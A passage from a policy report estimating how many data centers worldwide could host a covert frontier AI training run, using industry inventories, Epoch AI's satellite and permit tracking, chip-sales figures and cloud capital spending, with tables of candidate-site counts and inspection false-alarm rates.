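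The average hyperscale site is also too small for a frontier run. Synergy estimates that these sites hold 48% of the world's data center capacity but doesn't give the total in its public releases. The *Global Data Center Report* (2026) from the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body, puts the power consumption of all data centers at 67.7 GW. The European Commission cites a lower estimate from the International Energy Agency of 415 terawatt-hours a year, or 47 GW on average.

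If hyperscale sites account for 48% of either figure, have a cooling ratio of 1.2, and use 60–80% of their capacity, they have between 24 and 45 GW of IT power in total, or an average of 17 to 33 MW across 1,360 sites. Because the calculation combines sources with different dates and methods, it shows only that the average is several times too low.

Synergy's count also leaves out data centers, however large, that are run by anyone other than cloud and internet companies, such as militaries and government laboratories. More than half of the world's capacity falls outside the hyperscale count, with 20% in other colocation facilities and 32% in data centers that businesses run on their own premises. Most of these on-premises sites are probably small, but Synergy notes that AI has revived investment in them after a period of almost no growth.

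For outside observers searching for covert training, the location of hyperscale capacity may be more useful than the total. Twenty state or metropolitan markets hold 60% of that capacity, and the next twenty hold another 19%. Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing alone account for 17%. A new, very large data center far from these forty markets would have fewer legitimate data centers nearby that could explain a flag, while a covert facility in Northern Virginia or Beijing would be among the many large data centers that analysts expect to find there.

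### Specialist AI clouds and the 10 MW estimate

ABI Research's *Number of Neocloud-Operated Data Centers* (2026) comes closer to a count of AI sites. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, and the market research firm puts the number of data centers they operate at 696 in 2026. These sites are more likely than the average hyperscale site to have GPUs.

The count still includes ordinary computing, which ABI expects to become the larger share of neocloud capacity by 2035. ABI's public summary gives no sizes, so a rented hall with a few hundred GPUs may count as much as a campus with 100,000. It lists no sites in Latin America and only 35 in the Asia-Pacific region, which is low enough to suggest that the count includes few Chinese facilities.

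Adding ABI's 696 to Synergy's 1,360 gives 2,056, but this counts some sites twice because Synergy also includes CoreWeave, a neocloud. Leasing can also cause double counting, since about 40% of hyperscale capacity is in leased buildings, which a colocation directory may list under the landlord's name.

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), an early attempt to count data centers by size, estimated that the world probably had about 500 above 10 MW. That was a sensible cutoff in 2023. OpenAI's fleet used 1.9 kW per H100e that year, and at that rate 10 MW of IT power could support about 5,300 H100e. They could perform nearly 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

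The estimate of 500 data centers above 10 MW is now out of date. Synergy's figures imply about 1,000 hyperscale data centers at the end of 2023, so the estimate requires at least half of them to have had 10 MW or less, and more than half if other operators had any large data centers. That is possible, given how many small and old sites there were. Synergy's count then rose by about 360 in two years, and the average size of new sites climbed sharply. If nearly all of the additions are above 10 MW, the 2023 estimate would have grown to between 800 and 900 by the end of 2025, not counting neoclouds.

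The 10 MW threshold has become outdated even faster than the total. A 10 MW site would need about four years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so it now matters only if an operator splits a run across many sites. Splitting a 160 MW run ten ways requires 16 MW sites, and the number of those is probably closer to an updated version of Pilz and Heim's count than to the number of sites above 160 MW.

### How many sites remain

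None of these lists gives the number of sites above 160 MW, but together they put an upper limit on it. The 24 to 45 GW of hyperscale IT power could supply at most 150 to 280 sites of that size. Hyperscale capacity grew by 36% in the year to August 2026, according to Synergy Research Group, and a full year of growth at that rate would raise the limit to 200 to 380 sites.

The real number of hyperscale sites above 160 MW must be much lower, because hundreds of smaller sites hold part of the capacity and the largest campuses far exceed 160 MW. Amazon's New Carlisle alone has as much IT power as six minimum-size candidates. If half of the capacity is in sites below 160 MW, the limit falls to between 100 and 190, even after the extra year of growth. Large sites belonging to neoclouds, governments and other operators would add to the total, but the lists don't show how many there are.

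The inventories therefore support a count of about 2,000 sites if a searcher treats every hyperscale and neocloud data center as a possible host, and fewer than 400 if the searcher includes only hyperscale sites with enough power to host the run alone. At the 10% false alarm rate in the earlier example, the search would produce about 200 false flags in the first case and fewer than 40 in the second.

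Both figures include data centers that could not train a frontier model, because few of the lists record AI chips and none publishes the number at each site. A 200 MW data center full of ordinary servers, for example, draws power and gives off heat like one full of AI chips. A searcher with only these lists could not rule it out and would have to keep investigating it.

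## Satellite and permit trackers

Telling AI data centers from ordinary ones requires examining each site. Epoch AI does this using satellite images, permits and company documents. In late November 2026, it listed 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

Epoch AI publishes its site data and its method, so outsiders can see how it reached each estimate. Other trackers keep more of their work private. SemiAnalysis sells its data center model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Cleanview, which tracks American data centers of every kind, compiles its list from public records and provides building-level figures only to paying customers.

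### Finding and identifying a site

Epoch AI first learns of most data centers from written sources, including company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media and its own earlier research. For example, its analysts learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to those at a known Amazon data center in Indiana. The analysts sometimes find one site while searching for another. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

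Finding a data center without a lead is much harder, and the Federation of American Scientists concluded that ordinary optical satellite images are poorly suited to it. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one set covering Texas would cost at least about $10 million. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-meter pixels, which show cleared land and large new buildings, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimeters.

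A government with its own satellites would not face those prices, but its analysts would still have to decide which of the many large buildings to examine. They could look for a data center's power and cooling equipment. Backup generators usually appear as rows of narrow boxes without fans. Chillers, which remove heat from the building's cooling system, have many small fans on top, and cooling towers, which release heat into the air, have a few very large ones. A big building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. The appearance of data centers varies by country. In China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation may be indoors.

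### From cooling equipment to megawatts

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explains why the researchers look at cooling equipment. They want to know a site's power first, because computing capacity and cost follow from it, but they often have little direct information about it. Cooling equipment is visible from above, and its size depends on how much heat the computers give off.

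Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The division is necessary because power supplies and lighting also produce heat that the equipment has to remove.

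At one building on Google's Omaha site, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 MW, so the model was off by less than 1%.

That match supports the estimate of cooling capacity, but it doesn't confirm the estimate of IT power. Epoch AI puts the whole Omaha site, which has three buildings in operation, at 237 MW of IT power, or about 79 MW per building. Either Google has installed far more cooling than its present computers need, or the IT figure is too low. Epoch AI reports a similar conflict at Google's site in Storey County, Nevada, in the records republished by Globaia (2026). The cooling equipment for a new building there suggests a larger capacity than the backup generators do, and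 Epoch AI relies on the generators.

American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application often lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site at peak load, so their total capacity is a useful estimate of the facility's power. This method is becoming less reliable for the largest AI data centers, because some have backup capacity far below their peak load. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. However, many local governments do not put applications online, and practice varies even more outside the United States.

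Epoch AI compares sources when it has several. For Stargate Abilene it has six, including company statements and its own cooling and chip models, and their estimates of total facility power range from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, near the bottom of the range.

### From megawatts to chips

When a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI can calculate IT power directly. It multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then adds 14% for other computing equipment. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can seldom use it.

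Usually Epoch AI has to calculate the number of chips by dividing a building's IT power by the power needed per chip. It infers the type of chip from its separate estimates of which companies own which chips, assuming that a chip enters service about three months after its sale. The database would therefore list Nvidia B200 chips for a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of Google's sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs for a Google building that opened in early 2026.

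CoreWeave's site in southern Norway shows how much estimates of computing capacity depend on the chip type. The landlord announced a 42 MW building, and Globaia's copy of the Epoch AI data lists 20,096 B200 chips there, or 50,773 H100e. The chip count is an estimate, calculated by dividing 42 MW by about 2.1 kW per chip. If CoreWeave had installed H100s instead, the building would hold about 29,000 H100e, so a guess that was wrong by one chip generation would overstate its capacity by about three-quarters.

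The method is weakest where outsiders don't know who owns the hardware. At least eight of the listed sites have an undisclosed owner, including three run by the data center company QTS on adjoining land near Richmond, Virginia. The first has 238 MW of IT power, enough for the 160 MW training run. That site has been found and measured, but outsiders still don't know whose chips are inside, and an inspector would want to know that early.

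A campus can also mix AI chips with ordinary servers. Epoch AI estimates that only about 44% of the IT power at Amazon's New Albany campuses in Ohio serves leading AI chips, based on the types of computer Amazon offers for rent in the region. The database therefore lists 213 MW for campuses with roughly 480 MW of computing equipment, and heat measurements taken from above would reflect the larger figure.

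### Accuracy and blind spots

The cooling model has performed well where Epoch AI could check it. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases, it compared the model with a less direct reference, such as an IT power estimate based on a known number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors, so the model's errors at new sites may be larger than that range suggests.

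Product specifications leave more room for error. A cooling unit's actual capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how its owner runs it. Epoch AI's assessment of its overall error lies between the two. It expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 160 MW would have an 80% chance of being between about 114 and 224 MW.

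Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW. The analysts noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that turned 80 MW into 160 MW would have been harder to spot.

The model does not work on Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI says that such a building can still house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. At the ratio Epoch AI uses for Trainium2, 50,000 chips amount to about 33,000 H100e. That is less than a fifth of what is needed to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, so six such buildings would be enough. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as operators pack more power into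 each building, but an operator who wanted to avoid notice could accept lower density and a larger floor area.

Trackers can also miss a data center simply because no one has reported it. Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centers will not appear in news, rumors or databases, and that sites below 100 MW are especially easy to miss. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argues that the massive chillers at large sites are hard to hide. That is persuasive when a searcher is already looking at the right place, but less so for an unreported site, because nearly every discovery so far began with public information.

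### Comparing images with company announcements

Trackers rely heavily on public statements. The Federation of American Scientists study tested how accurate those statements were at two sites. One was a 100 MW data center, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman.

Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a satellite image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The schedule also slipped. The original announcement promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but the April update gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

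An image of the site from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, but nothing that identifies a future data center. The images were useful for checking the schedule once the company had said what it was building, but would have been much less useful to someone who did not know.

The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 first revealed that the site had 35. Satellite images could also have revealed the number, according to the study. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines xAI had approval for by then.

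Colossus also allowed a check on power estimates. The Memphis utility had said that one of the site's substations would supply 150 MW. The author inferred that another substation of roughly the same size would supply about as much, and the utility's later announcement confirmed this. Epoch AI's cooling-based estimate for the site was much less precise, at roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Even that range is enough to show that the site exceeds a 160 MW threshold.

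Both sites were well documented before the study began, and the author had worked on Epoch AI's database. The findings are good evidence that outsiders can follow construction at a known site and catch some false statements about it, but they don't show how often a searcher would find an undeclared site.

### How many listed sites are large enough

Some of the 99 entries have no computers running, because Epoch AI includes planned data centers once construction has started if they have a significant chance of completion. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site generally needs roughly 100 MW of IT power at full buildout to qualify. The threshold is lower outside the United States, but the database also includes some smaller American sites.

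Planned size is a poor basis for a count because trackers define it differently. Cleanview lists Meta's Hyperion campus at 6,500 MW when fully built, about four times the 1,632 MW that Epoch AI projects for 2028. For the Stargate site in New Mexico, Cleanview lists 2,450 MW and Epoch AI lists 1,750 MW. The first figure is exactly 1.4 times the second, and 1.4 is Epoch AI's default multiplier for cooling and other overhead, so Cleanview may be reporting total power and Epoch AI only IT power.

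Counting only capacity in operation avoids that problem but requires judging when a building started operating. Analysts look for cars in the parking lot, vapor above the cooling towers, and the colored smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. At an Alibaba site in China, snow in the fan openings of some chillers suggested that those chillers were off. Without such signs, Epoch AI often assumes that a building starts operating about three months after it looks finished. These judgments can be wrong. Epoch AI counts a building at Lake Mariner in New York as operational from March 2026, mainly because of the landlord's statements, although drone video from May showed no fans moving.

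The site-level records in Globaia's copy date from September 4, 2026, when the database held 13.3 GW of operating IT power. At least six of the listed sites had no AI capacity running. Combining those records with Epoch AI's later figures for the largest sites gives minimum counts by size:

- 59 sites with at least 50 MW in operation
- 44 with at least 100 MW
- 29 with at least 160 MW, the working size for a frontier run in 2026
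- 10 with at least 300 MW

The ten include DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia, whose capacity figure Epoch AI raised to 473 MW in the autumn. These counts are minimums because Epoch AI has added 13 sites since mid-September and others have grown. But the 59 sites account for about 13.5 GW of the 15.7 GW total. The remaining 2.2 GW could supply at most 13 more sites of 160 MW, not counting any that were just below that size and have since passed it.

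Twelve of the sites have between 114 and 160 MW, and another twelve have between 160 and 224 MW, so a typical error could move any of these 24 across the 160 MW line. Errors in opposite directions would largely cancel in the total, but they matter more to an inspector working from a list of sites, who could easily leave out a real candidate.

Screening sites by chips instead of power gives a somewhat different list. Of the sites, 23 have the 186,000 H100e needed to complete 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Eight that pass the power test fail this one, mostly because they hold older or less efficient chips. Two Google sites pass with less than 160 MW, including one in Kansas City with an estimated 203,000 H100e on 105 MW. Operators could refit the eight failing sites with new chips, so those sites may soon pass.

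The count depends slightly on how sites are separated. Epoch AI has three entries for the adjoining QTS sites near Richmond, which total 562 MW, and two for Lake Mariner, where different companies own the hardware. Merging the Richmond entries would lower the count of sites above 160 MW by one, because two of the three exceed that size individually.

### From the list to a world total

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch derives the world total from its estimates of chip sales, which are also the source of much of the uncertainty.

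If the missing sites are as large on average as the listed ones, the world total is about 215 (99 divided by 0.46), with a range of about 125 to 330 across the coverage interval. If the missing sites average a third of that size, three times as many are needed to hold the missing capacity, and the total rises to about 450.

The missing sites are probably smaller, because Epoch AI generally researches the largest first. Its coverage has also grown more slowly as it has worked down the list. The original 13 sites, all in the United States, held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. By September 2026, 86 sites held 44%, according to Epoch AI. Since then, it has added 13 sites, and the share has risen by only two percentage points. World capacity was growing meanwhile, so these figures understate what each new site contributed, but the slowdown is still large.

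The database probably also has some big omissions. It mostly covers the United States, with 15 of the listed sites in Texas alone. It generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, even though their owners may have refitted them for AI. A large campus in a country with no public permits and little local press coverage could easily be missing.

Smaller missing sites raise the total but lower the number that could host a frontier run. The table applies both assumptions to each size, using original calculations from Epoch AI's figures:

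| IT power in operation | Listed sites, at least | World total if missing sites are as large | World total if missing sites are a third as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size, including sites not yet running | 99 | 215 | 450 |
| 50 MW or more | 59 | 130 | 180 |
| 100 MW or more | 44 | 95 | 80 |
| 160 MW or more | 29 | 65 | 45 |
| 300 MW or more | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The first column of world totals assumes that missing sites have the same mix of sizes as listed ones. The second assumes that each missing site is a third the size of its listed counterpart. A missing site would then reach 160 MW only if its listed counterpart had at least 480 MW, and Epoch AI lists just five sites that large.

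Both columns depend on assumptions that could be wrong. Coverage is a share of computing capacity, so using it to scale up a count of sites by power assumes that the missing sites have chips similar to those at the counted sites. If their chips are less efficient, they need more power for the same capacity, and more of them will exceed 160 MW. The top row also includes sites still under construction. Leaving out the six that had no AI capacity running in September would reduce 215 to about 200.

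Scaling up the count of 23 sites that have enough chips gives about 50 sites worldwide under either assumption about size, and avoids the mismatch between power and computing capacity. Across the coverage interval, the estimate ranges from about 30 to 75 sites by chips and from about 35 to 95 by power. The best estimate from this tracker is therefore about 50 sites that could each host a frontier run alone, with a plausible range of 30 to 95. This is well below the industry inventories' upper limit of 100 to 190 hyperscale sites, even though it also includes other operators' sites.

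At a 10% false alarm rate, 50 innocent candidates would produce about five false flags, which inspectors limited to seven visits a year could check. Large data centers without AI chips, which Epoch AI's list leaves out, could produce more false flags.

The 46% coverage describes data centers whose owners mostly announced them, applied for permits and made no effort to hide, so it doesn't measure the chance that Epoch AI would find a covert site. That chance is probably lower, because an operator building a hidden facility would try to avoid publicity, paperwork and press attention, which are Epoch AI's three usual starting points. A hidden training run, however, could be at any of the 29 listed sites above 160 MW.

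## Chip sales and capital spending

Epoch AI estimates its coverage from chip sales, which also limit the number of candidate sites. Every site needs chips, so a searcher can calculate the largest possible number of sites from the total supply without finding any of them. Capital spending, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, gives a rougher estimate of how much capacity they are adding.

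### How many chips manufacturers have sold

Chip companies seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI usually estimates them from financial data. For Nvidia, it divides the company's reported revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. For example, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. If about 80% came from the H100 and the similar H200, at an average of $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them that year.

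Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed shipment figures that can be used to check this method. Through October 2025, the company had shipped 4 million chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million from the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined count is almost right, but it undercounts Blackwell chips, each of which has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so its total in H100e is about 7% too low.

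Estimates for other manufacturers rest on weaker evidence. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements. It estimates the price per chip from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates. *AI Chip Sales* describes the Amazon figures as the least certain and gives most estimates a 90% interval that spans a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The database leaves out smaller manufacturers such as Cerebras and Groq because Epoch AI does not expect that including them would change the total meaningfully.

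In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of the year.

Two calculations give a total of about 42 million H100e for September 2026. The first adds later sales to the 16 million H100e of September 2025. The shipments by manufacturer in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million H100e for the last quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, manufacturers sold another 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. The second calculation multiplies the same 16 million by 2.6, because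 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

The two results draw on much the same data, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring. Google's TPUs allow a better test. At the same growth rate, TPU shipments would be 1.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate that Broadcom shipped 2 million. Nvidia's sales are harder to extrapolate because the company is between chip generations. It had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July, and Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth, though they are not statistically significant.

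Not all of these chips are running. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that it took only weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a chip goes to a server manufacturer, before any data center receives it. Epoch AI therefore estimated that 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were operating if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and 12 million if they start after two. By the same reasoning, 33 to 42 million H100e will be operating at the end of 2026.

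### From chips to gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full power simultaneously. This figure is for total facility power, which Epoch AI calculates as 2.5 times the chips' own rated power of about 12 GW. That difference is why The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a requirement of just over 10 GW for a slightly smaller stock of chips.

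IT power, the measure used for the 160 MW threshold, lies between the two. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.74 to convert the rated power of many AI chips into IT power, which also includes the rest of the server and the network. Applying this factor to all 12 GW gives about 21 GW of IT power at the end of 2025, or roughly 1 kW per H100e.

The chips sold since then are more efficient. At 0.85 kW per H100e, typical of the large Nvidia sites, the 22 million H100e sold in the first nine months of 2026 need about 19 GW, which raises the total to 40 GW. If efficiency has instead improved across the whole stock at its historical rate of 1.34 times a year, the total is about 35 GW. The tracker lists 15.7 GW at 46% coverage, which corresponds to a similar total of 34 GW worldwide. This estimate covers only deployed chips and assumes that unlisted sites are as efficient as the listed ones.

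The 40 GW figure is better for setting an upper limit, because an estimate that is too low could rule out sites that exist.

### The ceiling on the number of sites

If the world has P gigawatts of AI computing and a candidate site needs at least T gigawatts, the number of candidates, N, has a simple limit:

N ≤ P / T

For example, with 30 GW, at most 300 sites can have 100 MW each, and at most 100 can have 300 MW each. Dividing 30 GW of facility power by a threshold for IT power would raise the maximum number of sites by more than 40%.

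The table repeats the calculation for IT power and compares it with the world totals scaled up from Epoch AI's list of sites.

| Minimum IT power per site | Ceiling at end of 2025 (21 GW) | Ceiling in September 2026 (40 GW) | World total scaled up from the site list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 MW | 1,300 | 2,500 | No estimate |
| 100 MW | 210 | 400 | 80–95 |
| 160 MW | 130 | 250 | 45–65 |
| 300 MW | 70 | 130 | 15–20 |

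An estimate based on chip sales needs no conversion to power. The estimated 42 million H100e sold could equip at most about 225 sites at 186,000 H100e each. If actual sales were 1.5 times the estimate, the maximum would be about 340 sites. At the 10% false alarm rate used earlier, 225 sites with no covert training would produce about 22 false alarms.

The count would reach the ceiling only if every AI chip were running at a site of exactly the minimum size. A few large sites take up much of the supply. Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Abilene, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta together have about 4.4 GW of IT power, enough for 27 sites of 160 MW, but they count as only five. Many other chips are in sites too small to qualify, and some have not been installed.

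A more realistic estimate of the number of sites is total power multiplied by the share in sites above the threshold, then divided by the average size of those sites. The 29 sites of at least 160 MW on Epoch AI's list average roughly 350 MW and hold about two-thirds of its total power. If the same is true worldwide, 40 GW corresponds to about 76 such sites. If smaller sites hold half of the world's AI power, the number falls to 57. These results overlap with the tracker's 45 to 65, which is expected because they use the tracker's site sizes and the tracker's coverage estimate depends on chip sales.

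Chip sales also provide a check on the industry inventories, which implied that hyperscale data centers had 24 to 45 GW of IT power for all equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If that share still holds, their AI chips alone need about 28 GW. These companies also run huge numbers of ordinary servers, so the bottom of the inventory range is probably too low, even after another year of growth.

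A hidden facility with 186,000 H100e would hold 0.4% of the 42 million sold, far less than the error in the sales estimate, so comparing total sales with the chips at known sites could not reveal it. The tracker has yet to locate about half of the world's AI computing capacity, more than a hundred times what such a facility would need.

### What the largest companies spend

Fast-growing capital spending raises the ceiling. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a regular tally of cloud companies' capital spending, puts the combined total for Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Meta's figure matches the company report covered in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Microsoft's figure in the table is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

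Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. It uses the same figure for every type of chip because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. The last column shows each company's quarterly spending, converted to an annual rate and divided by $38 billion.

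| Company | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | IT power per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 8.3 GW |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 5.4 GW |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | 4.7 GW |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 3.7 GW |
| Total | About $210 billion | 22 GW |

Fitzgerald's total excludes Oracle, the other large cloud company in Epoch AI's ownership estimate. Every $10 billion Oracle spends per quarter would add about 1 GW a year.

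A single quarter may be unrepresentative. For all of 2026, the four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion, which converts to about 19 GW. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also gives a figure above $720 billion.

### Testing the conversion

Google's spending supports the way Epoch AI divides the cost. In the third quarter, about 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers, according to Fitzgerald. Epoch AI's cost model implies 68% and 32%. The similar split doesn't confirm the $38 billion total, since both parts could be wrong by the same proportion.

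Chip sales offer a check on the total. If sales keep growing at the same pace, the chips sold in 2026 will need about 20 to 28 GW of IT power, depending on their efficiency. The five largest cloud companies' 71% share would need 14 to 20 GW. The 19 GW from the four companies' spending plans is near the top of this range, and it does not include Oracle.

The conversion from spending to power works less well for Amazon, where it gives 8.3 GW. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), or about 2.25 million a year. Those chips would need about 1.9 GW of IT power if all were Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, which use roughly 0.84 kW each, or 4.7 GW if all were Nvidia B200s, which use 2.1 kW each.

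Much of that gap comes from spending on other things. D'Innocenzio notes that Amazon's planned $220 billion for 2026 includes robots and satellites. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, accounted for only $51.1 billion of its third-quarter spending, which converts to 5.4 GW a year. Using that figure for Amazon lowers the four-company total from 22 to 19 GW. The lower total still includes ordinary servers and storage, although Amazon (2026) attributes most of the past year's increase in property and equipment purchases to AI.

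Replacement chips also make the estimate too high. When a company replaces a building's old chips with new ones, it may greatly increase the building's H100e without adding power capacity or a new site.

Companies often pay for computing capacity long before it is ready. They can spend money on equipment deposits, unfinished buildings and uninstalled chips without adding a working site that year. Because spending is rising quickly, they are paying more for future capacity than they paid for the capacity arriving now, so converting current spending into capacity overstates what is ready.

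Leasing has the opposite effect. A company that puts its own chips in a rented building may pay the $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks while the landlord pays the other $12 billion. If the four companies rented all their buildings this way, $840 billion a year would equip 32 GW instead of 22 GW. The same would be true if they were filling buildings they had already paid for.

Accounting rules make leases harder to track. Meta (2026) counts principal payments on finance leases as capital spending, so the cost of a leased building can be spread over several years. Accountants treat these leases much like purchases. Meta also owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start leasing the facilities in 2028 and 2029. Its partners are responsible for the other roughly $33 billion, and Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's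 share will appear in its reported capital spending. Microsoft recently cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because of delays in capacity from other companies, which suggests the forecast includes some leased capacity.

Leasing may become more common as cash runs short. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. It did so at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta that quarter. At the end of September, Google had $152 billion in obligations, including leases that had not yet begun.

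The estimate also leaves out AI companies, smaller cloud firms, governments and most Chinese operators. Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would add about 26 GW a year. This is only moderately more than the 22 GW from the four companies, partly because the 22 GW figure includes some spending that has nothing to do with AI.

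### From gigawatts to new sites

Estimating the number of new sites from new capacity requires knowing how large the sites are and how much of the capacity goes to existing campuses. Abilene has added 618 MW since its first two buildings opened. That is enough for almost four new sites of 160 MW, but it did not change the number of sites.

The table shows how many new sites 22 GW a year would fill at different average site sizes, first if all of it went to new sites and then if half went to existing ones. The one-half share is an assumption.

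| Average size of a new site | New sites per year if they receive all the capacity | New sites per year if they receive half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 220 | 110 |
| 160 MW | 140 | 70 |
| 350 MW | 63 | 31 |
| 1,000 MW | 22 | 11 |

The results in the 350 MW row are still too high for a count of candidates, because some new capacity will go to sites below 160 MW. If sites of at least 160 MW receive two-thirds of the capacity, as on Epoch AI's list, the estimate falls from 31 new sites a year to about 21. The wide range in the table comes mainly from site size, which can't be determined from spending figures, so a useful count still requires satellite images and permits.

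Expanding existing sites can also create candidates. Any of the twelve listed sites between 114 and 160 MW would cross the threshold by adding at most 46 MW. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost no more than about $1.7 billion per site, less than 1% of what the four companies spent in the third quarter.

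## Evidence on China's data centers

Most of the spending in these estimates is American, and so are most of the sites that outsiders have found. In September 2026, only three of the 86 data centers in Epoch AI's database were in China: Huawei's Horinger campus, an Alibaba site in Hebei province (Epoch AI, *Alibaba Zhangbei*, 2026), and a campus in the city of Ulanqab that belongs to the data center company VNET. The VNET campus may serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

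| Site | Likely chips | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 |

All three sites meet the working threshold of 160 MW, but none has the 186,000 H100e needed to complete a 10²⁷-operation training run in 90 days. Alibaba's site falls furthest short because its H20 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls, have about 15% of an H100's peak speed.

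Together the three sites hold 236,000 H100e, roughly a tenth of what China's official figures imply for the whole country. Epoch AI estimated that its 86 sites covered 44% of the worldwide total. The United States has more unlocated chips than China, but the US government can require American companies to disclose their data centers, so the gap in China matters more when it looks for covert training abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Of the 42 million H100e sold worldwide, that would put 30 million in the United States, at least 10 million more than the whole database covers.

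### Official totals and cluster counts

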